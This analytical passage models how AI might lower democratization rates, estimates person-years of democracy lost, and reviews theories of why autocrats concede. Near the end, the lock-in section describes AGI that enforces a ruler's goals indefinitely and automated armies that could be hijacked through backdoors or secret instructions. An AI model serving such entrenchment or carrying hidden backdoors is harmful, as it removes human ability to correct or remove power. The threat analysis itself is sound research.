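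Autocratization has grown while AI has spread. The number of autocratizing countries rose from 28 a decade ago to a record 50 in 2021, then fell to 44. The number of closed autocracies rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025. But many individual cases have simpler explanations than AI. Soldiers seized power in Myanmar, Burkina Faso and Niger, and the Taliban took Afghanistan by force. In Hungary and India, elected leaders weakened the media and other checks on their power over many years, starting around 2010.

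In *The Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, Levitsky and Way argue that their field has misjudged the state of democracy because it swung from extreme optimism in the 1990s to extreme pessimism today. The choice of period also affects estimates of how much AI might reduce the chance that an autocracy becomes a democracy. The years from 1974 to the early 1990s include the one-time collapse of the Soviet bloc. The years since 2012 suggest a transition rate closer to 1 percent than 2 percent, but they may already include some effect of AI, though probably a small one.

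## A calculation of what would be lost

A simple model can turn these yearly rates into numbers of people. It treats every country as either a democracy or an autocracy and moves countries between the two at fixed rates. The results below illustrate how the loss depends on the rates and are not forecasts.

### The two-state model

Let a be the transition rate, b the breakdown rate, and d the share of countries that are democracies. Each year, new transitions add a(1 − d) to the share and breakdowns remove bd:

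d next year = d + a(1 − d) − bd

Suppose both rates are 2 percent. V-Dem counts 87 democracies among 179 countries, so d starts at 49 percent. In the first year, on average, about 1.8 autocracies would become democracies and about 1.7 democracies would break down, so d would hardly change.

The share stops changing when gains equal losses, that is, when a(1 − d) = bd. Solving for d gives the long-run share:

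d* = a/(a + b)

With both rates at 2 percent, the long-run share is 50 percent. Countries keep changing regime at that level, but equally often in each direction. If the share starts somewhere else, the gap between it and d* shrinks by a fraction a + b each year, so roughly e^(−(a+b)t) of the gap remains after t years. In this example, half of any gap closes in about 17 years.

The long-run share therefore depends on the ratio of the two rates, and how fast the share approaches that level depends on their sum. The starting share eventually stops mattering, as long as at least one of the rates is above zero.

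The political scientists Przeworski and Limongi (1997) used this model in *Modernization* to explain why rich countries tend to be democracies. They pointed out that if democracies never broke down, every country would eventually become one, however rarely dictatorships fell. By the same logic, if autocracies never become democracies, every country eventually becomes an autocracy, however rarely democracies break down.

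### Rates from earlier models

Przeworski and Limongi counted 49 transitions to democracy and 39 breakdowns in 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. The annual rates were 2.1 percent for transitions and 2.4 percent for breakdowns.

Later models have more than two types of regime. *Democratic Transitions* (Epstein, Bates and colleagues, 2006) added partial democracies, which have some but not all features of a full democracy. About 10 percent of partial democracies changed category each year, compared with 2 to 3 percent of autocracies and full democracies. Moves into or out of partial democracy made up 80 percent of all changes. *Simulating the Evolution of Global Democracy Levels* (Carlsen and Hegre, 2007) divided countries into four types. Merging either study's categories into two gives transition rates for the simpler model.

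| Source of the counts | Period | Transition rate | Breakdown rate | Long-run democratic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Przeworski and Limongi | 1950–1990 | 2.1% | 2.4% | 46% |
| Carlsen and Hegre | 1950–2000 | 2.2% | 2.3% | 48% |
| Epstein and colleagues, partial democracies as democracies | 1960–2000 | 2.7% | 2.8% | 49% |
| Epstein and colleagues, partial democracies as autocracies | 1960–2000 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 39% |

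The first three rows imply a long-run share close to today's 49 percent. The last row shows that a stricter definition of democracy lowers both rates, especially the transition rate.

Klimm (2022), in *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach*, used data from 1800 to 2018 to model how countries move along a 21-point scale from autocracy to democracy. In his model, about 46 percent of countries eventually are full democracies and 28 percent are autocracies, while partial democracies make up the rest. A full autocracy takes a median of 69 years to cross into the democratic half of the scale. Klimm thinks his data probably make moves towards democracy look too likely, because the past two centuries were unusually good for democracy.

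His method also gives every possible change of regime at least a small probability, including changes that no country has ever made. This guarantees that the model settles into a single long-run distribution, but it rules out lock-in by assumption.

### Four scenarios

Rates of 2 percent in both directions are a reasonable starting point. They are close to the post-war averages, and V-Dem's recent counts also imply a breakdown rate of at least 2 percent. The table compares this baseline with three ways AI might change the rates.

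| Scenario | Transition rate | Breakdown rate | Democracies after 50 years | Democracies in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has no effect | 2% | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| Fewer transitions | 0.5% | 2% | 28% | 20% |
| Frozen regime map | 0% | 0% | 49% | 49% |
| One-way loss | 0% | 2% | 18% | 0% |

If AI ended transitions to democracy while democracies kept breaking down at a constant rate, the number of democracies would halve about every 35 years, from 87 today to 32 after half a century. The number would hold steady only if AI also protected democracies from breakdown, and a technology that helps rulers keep power may not do that. It could even raise the breakdown rate if elected leaders used it against their opponents.

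The frozen map and the baseline have almost the same share of democracies after 50 years, but many of the democracies are different countries. In the baseline, about 40 of today's 92 autocracies would be democracies by then, and about 38 of today's 87 democracies would be autocracies. In the frozen map, none of these countries would have changed.

The results depend only moderately on the breakdown rate. If that rate were 1.5 percent, democracies would make up 56 percent of countries after 50 years in the baseline, 34 percent with fewer transitions and 23 percent in a one-way loss.

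### From countries to people

This calculation counts the person-years of democracy at stake, where a person-year is one person living for one year. For a country that is an autocracy today, the model gives the chance of being a democracy t years from now as d*(1 − e^(−(a+b)t)). This chance starts at zero and rises towards d*, which is 50 percent in the baseline. Adding up the chances over 50 years gives an average of about 14 years of democracy.

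If populations stay fixed and every country has the same rates, the 6 billion people in autocracies can expect about 85 billion person-years of democracy over the next 50 years. Many of those years would belong to people not yet born, who will replace those who die.

If no country switched between democracy and autocracy, people in autocracies would lose all 85 billion person-years of democracy, but the 2.2 billion people in democracies would be spared about 31 billion person-years of autocracy. The net loss is therefore about 54 billion person-years.

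| Scenario, compared with no effect of AI | People now in autocracies | People now in democracies | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer transitions | −59 billion | −7 billion | −66 billion |
| Frozen regime map | −85 billion | +31 billion | −54 billion |
| One-way loss | −85 billion | −9 billion | −94 billion |

*Person-years of democracy over 50 years.*

More democracy is lost in total if the transition rate falls to 0.5 percent than if every country keeps its current regime, even though some autocracies still democratize in the first case. But for people now living in autocracies, keeping current regimes is clearly worse. Subtracting one group's gain from another's loss also assumes that a year of democracy is worth the same to everyone, which is discussed in "Is lost democratization the greatest harm?".

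If AI stopped countries from switching between democracy and autocracy for ten years, and switching then resumed at its old rates, people in today's autocracies would lose about 25 billion person-years of democracy by year 50. That loss would never exceed about 30 billion, because the world would eventually reach the same balance of democracy and autocracy as it would have without the freeze. If the freeze were permanent, the loss would grow without limit, from about 5 billion person-years in the first decade to 85 billion after 50 years and about 226 billion after a century.

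### The effect of a lower baseline

These figures assume that 2 percent of autocracies would have democratized each year without AI. The next table shows the totals for lower rates.

| Transition rate without AI | Democracy expected by people in autocracies | Autocracy expected by people in democracies | Net effect of a frozen map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85 billion | 31 billion | −54 billion |
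| 1% | 48 billion | 35 billion | −13 billion |
| 0.5% | 26 billion | 38 billion | +12 billion |

*Person-years over 50 years, with a breakdown rate of 2 percent.*

At a transition rate of 0.5 percent, freezing every country's current regime would increase the total amount of democracy, because it would prevent more years of autocracy than of democracy. The two effects are equal when 6 billion times the transition rate equals 2.2 billion times the breakdown rate. With a breakdown rate of 2 percent, the break-even transition rate is about 0.7 percent, whatever the number of years. V-Dem's recent counts suggest a transition rate of at least 1 percent, which is not far above that.

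Changing the breakdown rate matters less to people in autocracies. If that rate were 1.5 percent, they could expect about 90 billion person-years of democracy at a transition rate of 2 percent, and about 28 billion at 0.5 percent.

### Large countries

The model treats all countries alike, so China and Fiji have the same chance of a transition. Because most of the largest countries are now autocracies, this assumption implies that the share of the world's people living in democracies would rise from about a quarter to 47 percent in 50 years, although the share of countries that are democracies would barely change. Much of the estimated loss comes from losing this projected increase, but the share of people living in democracies has fallen since 2005.

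Democracy Without Borders notes that four of the world's five most populous countries (India, China, Indonesia and Pakistan) are autocracies. Together they have more than half of the 6 billion people living under autocracy. China alone accounts for about 20 billion of the 85 billion person-years, but only 6 billion if its own transition rate is 0.5 percent. The total is also an average over very different futures. Even at 2 percent a year, China has more than a one-in-three chance of making no transition in 50 years, which would leave its people without democracy for that whole period.

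India's disputed classification matters even more. If India counts as a democracy, 4.6 billion people live in autocracies and 3.6 billion in democracies. The net loss if every country kept its current regime type then falls from 54 billion person-years to 14 billion, because India's people move from the group that loses its chance of democracy to the group that gains protection from democratic breakdown.

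### Why the rates are not fixed

Democracies are much less likely to break down in rich countries. Przeworski (2004), in *Capitalism, Development, and Democracy*, found that between 1950 and 1999 almost 9 percent of democracies broke down each year in countries with incomes below $1,000 per person, in 1985 dollars. None broke down in countries with incomes above $6,055, Argentina's level in the mid-1970s. If that pattern holds, a core of rich democracies would survive even if countries that lost democracy never regained it. It may not hold, since V-Dem now classifies Hungary, which is above that income, as an electoral autocracy.

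Political scientists disagree about whether rising incomes also make autocracies more likely to democratize. Przeworski and Limongi found little evidence that they do, and argued that democracy arises for many reasons but lasts mainly in rich countries. Epstein and colleagues found a statistical error in later work by Przeworski and his co-authors. Przeworski's team had tested whether income affected transitions to democracy differently from breakdowns of democracy, instead of whether it affected transitions at all. Correcting the error made income statistically significant in only one of the team's two main analyses. In Epstein and colleagues' own three-category model, higher incomes made democratization more likely. If they are right, economic growth would have raised the transition rate over time, and this report's model underestimates what would be lost in a freeze.

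Przeworski and Limongi found that autocracies became democracies at a rate of 3.6 percent a year in countries independent by 1950 and 0.6 percent a year in newer states. If every autocracy had the overall rate of 2.1 percent, nearly two-thirds would become democracies at least once within 50 years. If about half had the higher rate and half the lower, only 54 percent would, because the countries most likely to change would soon have done so, leaving mostly those with the lower rate.

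Breakdown rates may also fall as democracies mature. *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman 2023) attributes the recent decline in democracy largely to low incomes and young institutions in many third-wave democracies. Epstein and colleagues' results suggest that income matters more than age. After they adjusted for income, a full democracy's risk of decline rose for about twenty years and then levelled off.

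Estimates for single countries vary even more widely. Good Authority, a political science website, published a model that put the yearly risk of democratic breakdown at less than 1 in 3,000 for the United States in 2016 and 78 times that for Germany in 1932. V-Dem's downgrade of the United States for 2025 stopped short of a breakdown, but it is a reason to doubt that the risk was so small.

Carlsen and Hegre point out that fixed transition rates cannot be right if a transition in one country changes the chances of one in a neighbouring country. They estimated that a democracy with four neighbours had about 40 percent higher odds of still being a democracy, rather than an autocracy, the following year if one of those neighbours also became a democracy. Preventing one transition could therefore prevent others nearby, even in countries whose rulers had no advanced AI.

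Carlsen and Hegre built this influence into a simulation, but the world's average level of democracy still swung less in it than it had in the previous 50 years. They concluded that democracy also spreads in ways their model left out. Klimm found that removing the Soviet collapse from his data hardly changed the long-run shares. Waves may therefore affect when transitions happen more than how many eventually happen, though a lull of several decades would cover most of a person's life.

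Waves also make the baseline hard to estimate. At 2 percent a year, about 16 autocracies would have become democracies between 2017 and 2025, but Nord and colleagues describe only eight. If this apparent shortfall is temporary, 2 percent remains a fair baseline, and people in autocracies would lose about 85 billion person-years of democracy if every country kept its current regime. If the shortfall would have lasted without AI, the figure is closer to 48 billion.

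## Theories of why rulers concede democracy, and what AI changes

The third premise is that AI lowers the transition rate. Judging it requires a theory of why autocrats give up power. In the best-known formal theory, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, the rich extend the vote when they fear a revolution and have no better way to prevent one.

### Revolution, promises and repression

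Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, divide society into a rich elite that governs and a poor majority that has no vote but could revolt. The danger to the elite varies over time and is greatest in a recession, when people have less to lose from unrest. Many of Latin America's transitions happened during economic crises.

Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, gives a simpler version of the model. Let θ be the elite's share of national income, and μ the share of output that a revolution would permanently destroy. A revolution always succeeds in this model, and the poor divide whatever is left. They have 1 − θ of the original income without a revolution and 1 − μ after one, so they gain from revolting if

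θ > μ

For example, suppose national income is 100 and the richest tenth of the population receives 50. If a revolution destroyed 42, the poor would have the remaining 58 instead of 50.

The elite could try to buy off the poor. Suppose the poor's preferred tax rate gives them an extra 10 a year and costs the elite 20, with the difference lost because high taxes discourage production. But the poor can organise a revolution only now and then, and the elite has no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed. Suppose the danger arises in one decade out of five, on average, and people care half as much about each decade as about the one before. Payments made only in dangerous decades are then worth as much to the poor as a steady 6 a year. That brings them to 56, which is still less than 58, so they revolt.

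Giving the poor the vote solves this problem of trust, because they are the majority and can set the tax themselves in every decade. They then have 60, which is better than a revolution, and the elite keeps 30 instead of losing everything.

The elite's other option is repression, which costs everyone a share κ of their income for as long as it lasts. The elite needs repression only in the dangerous decades, which carry 60 percent of the weight in its calculation. Democracy would cost it 20 of its 50 in every decade. The two options cost it the same when

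κ = 20 / (50 × 0.6) ≈ 0.67

In this example, democracy arrives only if the poor could gain from a revolution and repression would cost more than two-thirds of the elite's income. If repression would cost less than that, the elite represses.

### How AI changes the calculation

AI could lower κ, since software that reads messages and recognises faces costs less than a large network of informants. It could also raise μ, because a revolution against armed drones might destroy more. The model assumes that every revolution succeeds, so a lower chance of success also has to be represented as a higher μ.

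| Situation | Poor now | Poor after a revolution | Poor under democracy | What the elite does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, repression costs 70% of income | 50 | 58 | 60 | Extends the vote |
| AI cuts the cost of repression to 20% | 50 | 58 | 60 | Represses |
| Instead, AI raises the share a revolution destroys to 55% | 50 | 45 | 60 | Concedes nothing |
| The same, and the elite's income share rises to 70% | 30 | 45 | about 52 | Represses |

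*Repression costs 70 percent of income in every row except the second.*

In the third row the elite doesn't need to repress, so a country could lose its prospect of democracy without any increase in arrests. A much smaller change would also be enough. If a revolution destroyed 45 percent of output instead of 42, it would leave the poor with 55, so they would accept the elite's occasional payments, worth 56, instead of the vote. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) gives the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck as the classic case, because he introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the party competing for the same workers.

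The last row shows an effect in the opposite direction. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that if labour's share of income shrinks, most income will go to the owners of capital and land. When the poor have only 30, even a revolution that destroys more than half the economy would leave them better off. People replaced by machines also have less to lose from unrest.

But a more unequal society would vote for heavier taxes, so democracy would cost the elite more. If taxes discourage production in the same way as before, the elite in the last row would rather give up its entire income during the dangerous decades than accept democracy. Acemoglu concludes that democracy emerges only at intermediate levels of inequality. Automation that greatly enriched the elite would therefore make revolution more tempting without making democracy more likely.

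If AI increases inequality, it could also make existing democracies less stable. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the rich in very unequal democracies have more reason to back a coup, and they cite Argentina, which moved in and out of democracy several times between 1912 and 1983. If transitions to democracy also became rarer, more countries would lose democracy and fewer would regain it.

Surveillance might also make dangerous decades rarer. Promises of payment would then be even less believable, but the elite would need to repress less often. If danger arose in one decade out of twenty instead of one out of five, the elite would accept repression costing up to 76 percent of its income.

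### Whether fear of revolution explains real transitions

*Crisis without Collapse* cites research by Aidt and Jensen which found that European governments between 1820 and 1938 tended to extend the vote when signs of revolution increased. According to Acemoglu, they also used political change in neighbouring countries to help separate cause from coincidence. This test is imperfect because a neighbour's reforms can spread ideas as well as fear. Acemoglu describes the evidence for his theory as supportive but far from complete.

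Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of modern democracy. He notes that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, yet needed NATO's air power to remove Muammar Gaddafi. But this evidence concerns only armed civilians. Unarmed crowds can threaten a ruler if workers strike or soldiers change sides, and Chenoweth found that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than armed ones. Von Knebel also chose to study transitions that rulers led or helped along, and he accepts that elites in Britain, France, Sweden and Germany were trying to prevent unrest. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's 1832 reform, reportedly said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

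Haggard and Kaufman's *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012) is the best test of the theory on more recent transitions. They examined every transition between 1980 and 2000 in two standard datasets to see whether each had followed the steps in the model. A case counted if poorer groups or their representatives had threatened the rulers with demands that included redistribution, and if the growing burden of repression then seemed to have made the rulers compromise or leave. Even though Haggard and Kaufman gave the theory the benefit of the doubt, only 55 percent of the transitions in one dataset and 58 percent in the other fitted it.

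The evidence is weaker for the theory's claim that higher inequality leads to repression than for the claim that pressure from below matters. Around 30 percent of transitions took place in the most unequal third of countries, where the theory predicts that elites would choose repression, and most of those transitions followed the kind of conflict the theory describes.

If AI had prevented all the transitions that fitted the theory and none of the others, a transition rate of 2 percent would have fallen to about 0.9 percent. Autocracies would still become democracies at that rate, but in the two-state model, people now living in autocracies would lose about 41 billion of the 85 billion person-years of democracy they could otherwise expect over 50 years.

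The true effect could be larger, because crowds also mattered in some of the transitions that did not fit. Haggard and Kaufman place Czechoslovakia in 1989 in that group, although mass demonstrations and a general strike preceded the end of communist rule there. Aleman and Yang found that transitions from 1970 to 1999 depended mainly on how strongly the opposition had mobilised, and that demands for redistribution were not enough to explain them. A technology that kept crowds from forming could therefore prevent transitions even when the crowds wanted something other than redistribution.

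### The declining value of workers

Industrialisation may have helped democracy by changing what rulers and the rich needed from everyone else. Landowners had good reason to fear voters, who could divide up an estate without ruining it. A factory was harder to divide, and its owner could threaten to invest elsewhere, which limited how heavily voters would tax. Industry also needed educated workers, so the rich benefited from the schools their taxes funded. Workers had also moved to cities, where they could organise, and their strikes could cost employers a great deal.

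Automation could reverse much of this. The online essay *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* (2026) argues that strikes lose their force if production hardly falls when people stop working, and that governments have less reason to respond to workers if the economy depends mainly on computing power and energy.

Some writers on the long-term future suspect that democracy is temporary. States have existed for about five thousand years, and until the last two centuries nearly all of them were autocracies. Other trends have lasted a century or two and then reversed, including democracy in ancient Greece and witch-hunting in early modern Europe. On this view, democracy spread because industrial elites had less to fear from voters than landowners did, and more to fear from angry workers and conscripts.

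Full automation would remove both conditions. Elites could refuse democracy at less risk, because strikes and draft resistance would no longer hurt anyone and machines could break up protests. The rich would gain nothing from educating the poor. Elites would also have more to lose from democracy, because most people might depend on welfare and vote for drastic redistribution, since taking over automated companies would disrupt production little and the owners could hardly claim to have earned their wealth by working.

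Critics of this argument object to the historical comparison. Examples of trends that reversed do not show how often such trends reverse, because nobody has compiled a full list that includes those that lasted. Christianity, Islam and the state all survived far beyond their first two centuries. The fact that democracy was rare for so long is also weak evidence about its future if industrialisation ended that rarity. The forecast then depends almost entirely on whether automation will reverse the effects of industrialisation.

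Oil-rich states partly show how governments behave when they don't depend on their people's work. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, argues that such governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens, and that governments funded by taxes on AI could lose it too. The paper exaggerates in saying that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Von Knebel thinks that the Gulf monarchies' generous services help keep them in power, and that rulers who no longer need workers might provide similar services. People could live comfortably on their government's AI revenue and still have no way to remove that government.

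Von Knebel's own conclusions come from a review of research in political science, economics and security studies. He grouped the explanations for democracy's rise and survival, assessed the evidence for each, and used forecasts about automation to judge which of the supporting conditions would last. He gives five reasons for concern about advanced AI:

- Rulers would have less need to give ordinary people political rights in return for serving as soldiers or skilled workers.
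- Autocrats could process information and make decisions better, which has been one of their main weaknesses.
- The least scrupulous users of AI might gain the most, because they would deploy it with the least care.
- Military AI could make autocracies cheaper to run and harder to overthrow in a coup.
- Greater inequality would make democratization less likely.

The second of these could also mean that fewer transitions begin with a ruler's mistake. The review probably makes the outlook seem worse than it is, because von Knebel largely leaves out causes such as democratic neighbours and a country's earlier experience of political competition. He considers them less central and harder to influence, but they are among the causes that automation affects least.

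### The end of mass armies

Rulers who needed millions of soldiers had to offer them something in return. Von Knebel cites research showing that most European countries introduced universal suffrage around the time of a major war. Wars also required higher taxes, and taxpayers could demand a say in government. If machines do the fighting, rulers no longer need to offer people anything in return for military service.

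Rulers could also offer people things other than the vote. Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) quotes a summary of work by the economists Alesina, Reich and Riboni, who argue that from the late eighteenth century elites persuaded people to fight by providing public services, taking less for themselves and building a shared national identity. An autocrat can do all three without holding an election.

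Mass armies also declined long before modern AI. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) collected data on the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, an army of millions would have starved because it could not have carried enough food or found enough along its route. After 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, armies grew sharply, and some eventually included a tenth of their country's population. They shrank again after about 1970, as missiles and other precision weapons allowed them to strike from a distance.

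The third wave of democratization began in 1974, just after that turning point, so dozens of countries became democracies when the great powers already needed fewer soldiers. Smaller countries may have relied on conscripts for longer, but the need for mass armies can hardly explain most of the recent transitions. Removing what is left of that need would probably lower today's transition rate only a little.

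### Soldiers, police and officials who refuse

Even a ruler who does not need a mass army needs people to carry out his orders. Police must arrest protesters, soldiers must fire on crowds that will not leave, and officials must falsify the results if he loses an election. Refusing alone is risky for any of them, but much less so if many others refuse too. A large crowd can therefore bring down a much better-armed regime, because soldiers see that the government may fall and that they may have to answer for shooting people, perhaps including their own neighbours. Once some units stop obeying, as in Lisbon in 1974, the rest have less reason to keep obeying.

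Acemoglu and Robinson's model reduces all this to the cost of repression. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concludes that a dictator would no longer depend on people's cooperation if AI systems loyal to him could do the work of soldiers and officials. Amodei fears that a drone army could have too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate it without anyone else's consent. Such an army would have no soldiers who might refuse to fire because they feared being on the losing side or recognised a relative in the crowd.

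A ruler could benefit from automating only part of his security forces. If software allowed him to control a capital city with 5,000 police instead of 50,000, he could keep the most loyal tenth and pay them far more. Refusal to follow orders would then have to spread among officers chosen for their loyalty. This could happen well before machines replaced most workers, so it is a nearer threat to democratization than the loss of strikes as leverage.

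Full replacement is much further away. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* notes that autonomous forces will still need people for maintenance, supplies and organisation, and Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the drones in Ukraine were not yet fully autonomous. Even a handful of operators could turn against the ruler. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that someone could seize an automated army through a backdoor, secret instructions or a cyberattack. AI could therefore replace the risk of mutiny with a risk of hijacking. That would make a ruler less secure, but it would do little for democracy, because new autocracies have followed most coups, and a person who captured a robot army would not need popular support either.

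*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* (2026), another online essay, suggests that robot soldiers may follow orders that people would refuse, which may make mass protest easy for governments to ignore. One reader replied that force alone cannot hold a modern country, because a hostile population can sabotage the mines, factories and power lines that the machines need. The discussion came down to whether the ruler would kill or expel most of the population. Few rulers would go that far while they still depended on people's work, so the threat of sabotage protects people most where the economy still needs them. Automating the police would make a ruler more secure if the economy were also automated, and vice versa.

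### Causes that AI leaves largely in place

More than 40 percent of the transitions that Haggard and Kaufman studied did not fit the model of conflict between rich and poor. They trace these to foreign pressure, splits within the elite, and rulers who expected to do well under democracy.

Of the causes of democratization, foreign pressure is the one that domestic surveillance affects least. Outside military intervention was decisive in Grenada, Panama and Haiti. After the Cold War, aid donors pushed several poor African governments towards elections by withholding money or threatening to, and surveillance does not replace lost aid. AI could still weaken this pressure if it made a government rich enough to do without aid. Donors have never had such power over China. Democratic neighbours also help a country democratize, though AI could leave it with fewer of them.

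Some rulers allowed free elections because they expected to keep much of their power, either by writing the new rules or by relying on a strong party. Haggard and Kaufman suggest that this is easier when there is little threat from below, so a ruler whom AI had made secure might be more willing to risk elections. However, opening up also appealed to rulers because it relieved them of the burden of repression, and AI would make that burden lighter.

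AI may reduce the threat that splits within the elite pose to a dictator. Kaire (2026) argues in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* that new sources of wealth let a dictator bring in new allies and weaken the old ones. In China, Xi Jinping has put a close ally in charge of the commission overseeing science and technology, and the state has promoted AI companies that follow his priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. If the new technology elite owes its position to Xi, he has less to fear from the rest of the party. Kaire thinks it is too early to know how far this will go.

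New wealth can also create rivals. Haggard and Kaufman describe research by Ansell and Samuels, who found that democratization was more likely where income inequality was rising. They attributed this to a growing business class that challenged the old landowners. Owners of AI companies might likewise want courts and a legislature to protect them from the ruler, unless he controls the chips and contracts they depend on.

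Older theories put more weight on economic development, education and culture. *Democracy, Democratization, Institutions, and Inequality* (2025) contrasts Acemoglu and Robinson's work with the modernization theory of the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset, who expected economic growth to lead to democracy. If Lipset was right, growth from AI would raise the rate of transitions to democracy, though perhaps not if a few people owned the machines that produced it. Acemoglu is sceptical of explanations based on enlightened ideas, because democracy has usually emerged from intense conflict and such ideas do not explain why it came to one country decades before another.

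People who want to choose their government will still want to when AI can do their jobs. But AI could also be used to change what they want. Amodei worries that a personal AI assistant that knew someone for years could gradually shape all of that person's opinions to suit the government. No regime has yet shown that it can do this to a whole population. If one could, fewer people would want a different government, which would weaken a cause of democratization that cheaper policing does not affect.

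## Could an autocracy become permanent?

An autocracy can last a very long time without being permanent. If 1 percent of autocracies become democracies each year, an autocracy has a 37 percent chance of going a century without becoming one, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of going a thousand years. Even if AI cut the rate to 0.1 percent, nearly two-thirds of autocracies would become democracies at least once within a thousand years. For an autocracy to become permanent, its yearly chance of becoming a democracy must fall to zero or keep shrinking towards it.

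Whether autocracies became permanent or only very durable would make little difference to people alive today and would matter mainly to later generations. If each autocracy had a 0.1 percent chance of a transition a year, 95 percent would go fifty years without one. In the two-state model, people in today's autocracies would then lose about 80 billion of the 85 billion person-years of democracy they could otherwise expect.

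### Why totalitarian regimes ended

Caplan asked whether the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were bound to be short-lived or just happened to be. He concluded that they could have lasted much longer, though he had few cases to study and counted the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as roughly one case.

Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war, and Hitler's own generals had wanted a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Communist rule was very secure even while both men were starving millions of people, so economic failure did not bring their systems down. Those systems changed under successors who were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping largely returned Chinese farming to private hands. Mikhail Gorbachev began moderate reforms that got out of control,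 and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

Caplan thinks these successors lost faith mainly because freer countries existed. Senior officials were the most likely to travel, and they could see that foreigners were richer and happier. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it then stops learning from the rest of the world and may fall so far behind that other states can remove it at little risk. Totalitarian rulers therefore had to choose between exposing their future leaders to the outside world and becoming weak.

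Caplan doubted that better surveillance would help autocrats much. He argued that after Stalin, the Soviet Union could keep people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and that the main threat to the regime came from officials who hid their doubts. He thought autocrats would gain more from brain scans that could detect those doubts, drugs or genetic engineering that could make people docile, and medicine that could keep a ruler alive indefinitely.

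AI might now do some of the screening that Caplan imagined brain scans doing. A system that had read an official's messages for thirty years might identify a future Gorbachev before he reached the top. But Caplan's account suggests that the Politburo lacked determination more than information, because it could have limited its choice to hardliners and did not. Better screening would not have helped unless Gorbachev's colleagues had cared enough to act on the results.

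Caplan notes that many ordinary autocracies provide reasonable prosperity, so contact with richer countries demoralises their leaders only mildly, and that this form of government has historically been quite durable. Ordinary autocracies also have less to preserve than totalitarian regimes. Under Deng, China changed its leadership, its economic system and the harshness of its rule, but it remained a dictatorship. Rulers who want only to avoid free elections can allow all of those changes, so permanent autocracy would be easier to achieve than permanent totalitarianism.

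### How AI could carry out a ruler's goals after his death

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, proposes a more direct answer to the problem of succession. A ruler could hand power to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Such a system would not die or abandon the ruler's aims. William MacAskill retells the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), using the example of a dominant world power that wants to make its constitution permanent.

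The rulers first train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. Everything the system has learned, including this goal, consists of numbers that a computer can copy exactly. The rulers keep copies in several places, use error-correcting software to repair any damage, and move the system to new machines as the old ones wear out. This preserves the constitution's interpreter as well as its text, whereas each generation of judges reads an ordinary written constitution differently, even when the text survives unchanged.

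The rulers then give the AGI the means of enforcement. They could let it run the country, or they could order every military and police machine to obey the constitution and refer disputed cases to the AGI. The machines would also watch for anyone building forces with other loyalties. They would have to keep learning as the world changed, which might alter their goals, so the original AGI would periodically check the later versions. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to say what they meant by the US Constitution.

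The system must also survive disruption from outside. Advanced AI could predict most natural disasters and prepare for them. New inventions would stop disrupting it once people and machines had discovered nearly everything. A dominant world power would have no foreign army to fear. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution protected this way could last for millions of years.

MacAskill adds that rulers would not need all this at the start. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, then use those twenty to prepare for another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the risk of falling was 10 percent in the first ten years, 5 percent in the next twenty and 2.5 percent in the next forty, and kept halving, the government would have an 81 percent chance of never falling. If the risk stayed at 10 percent in every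 period, the government would eventually fall, but it would have about a one-in-three chance of lasting ten thousand years.

The history of past regimes only slightly supports the idea that an autocracy could become permanent. Randahl found that the risk of collapse declines as a regime ages, but old regimes still fall.

The whole argument depends on these assumptions:

- Someone builds AGI, and it can replace the soldiers, police and officials a ruler now needs.
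- The AGI reliably does what it is told, even in situations that its makers did not foresee, and goes on doing so as it learns.
- The ruler settles on a goal and gives the AGI enough power to enforce it against his own heirs.
- Nobody inside the country can capture the system, reprogram it or switch it off.
- No foreign power is both able and willing to overthrow the regime.
- The regime can always get new chips, electricity and repairs.

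The arrival of AGI is probably the least doubtful of these. When MacAskill wrote in August 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2100. Reliable obedience is much less certain. Developers cannot guarantee it in the systems they sell today, and a small error in a system's goals could matter a great deal over a thousand years.

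### An ordinary autocracy

An autocracy of 30 million people that buys its chips and AI abroad would not need to invent anything to use AI to keep power. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by Stephen Clare, includes a scenario in which the government of one large country buys, copies or steals the technology and uses it to entrench itself at home. Caplan doubted that any country could keep an AI breakthrough to itself for long enough to take over the world. If he was right, other autocracies would soon have it too.

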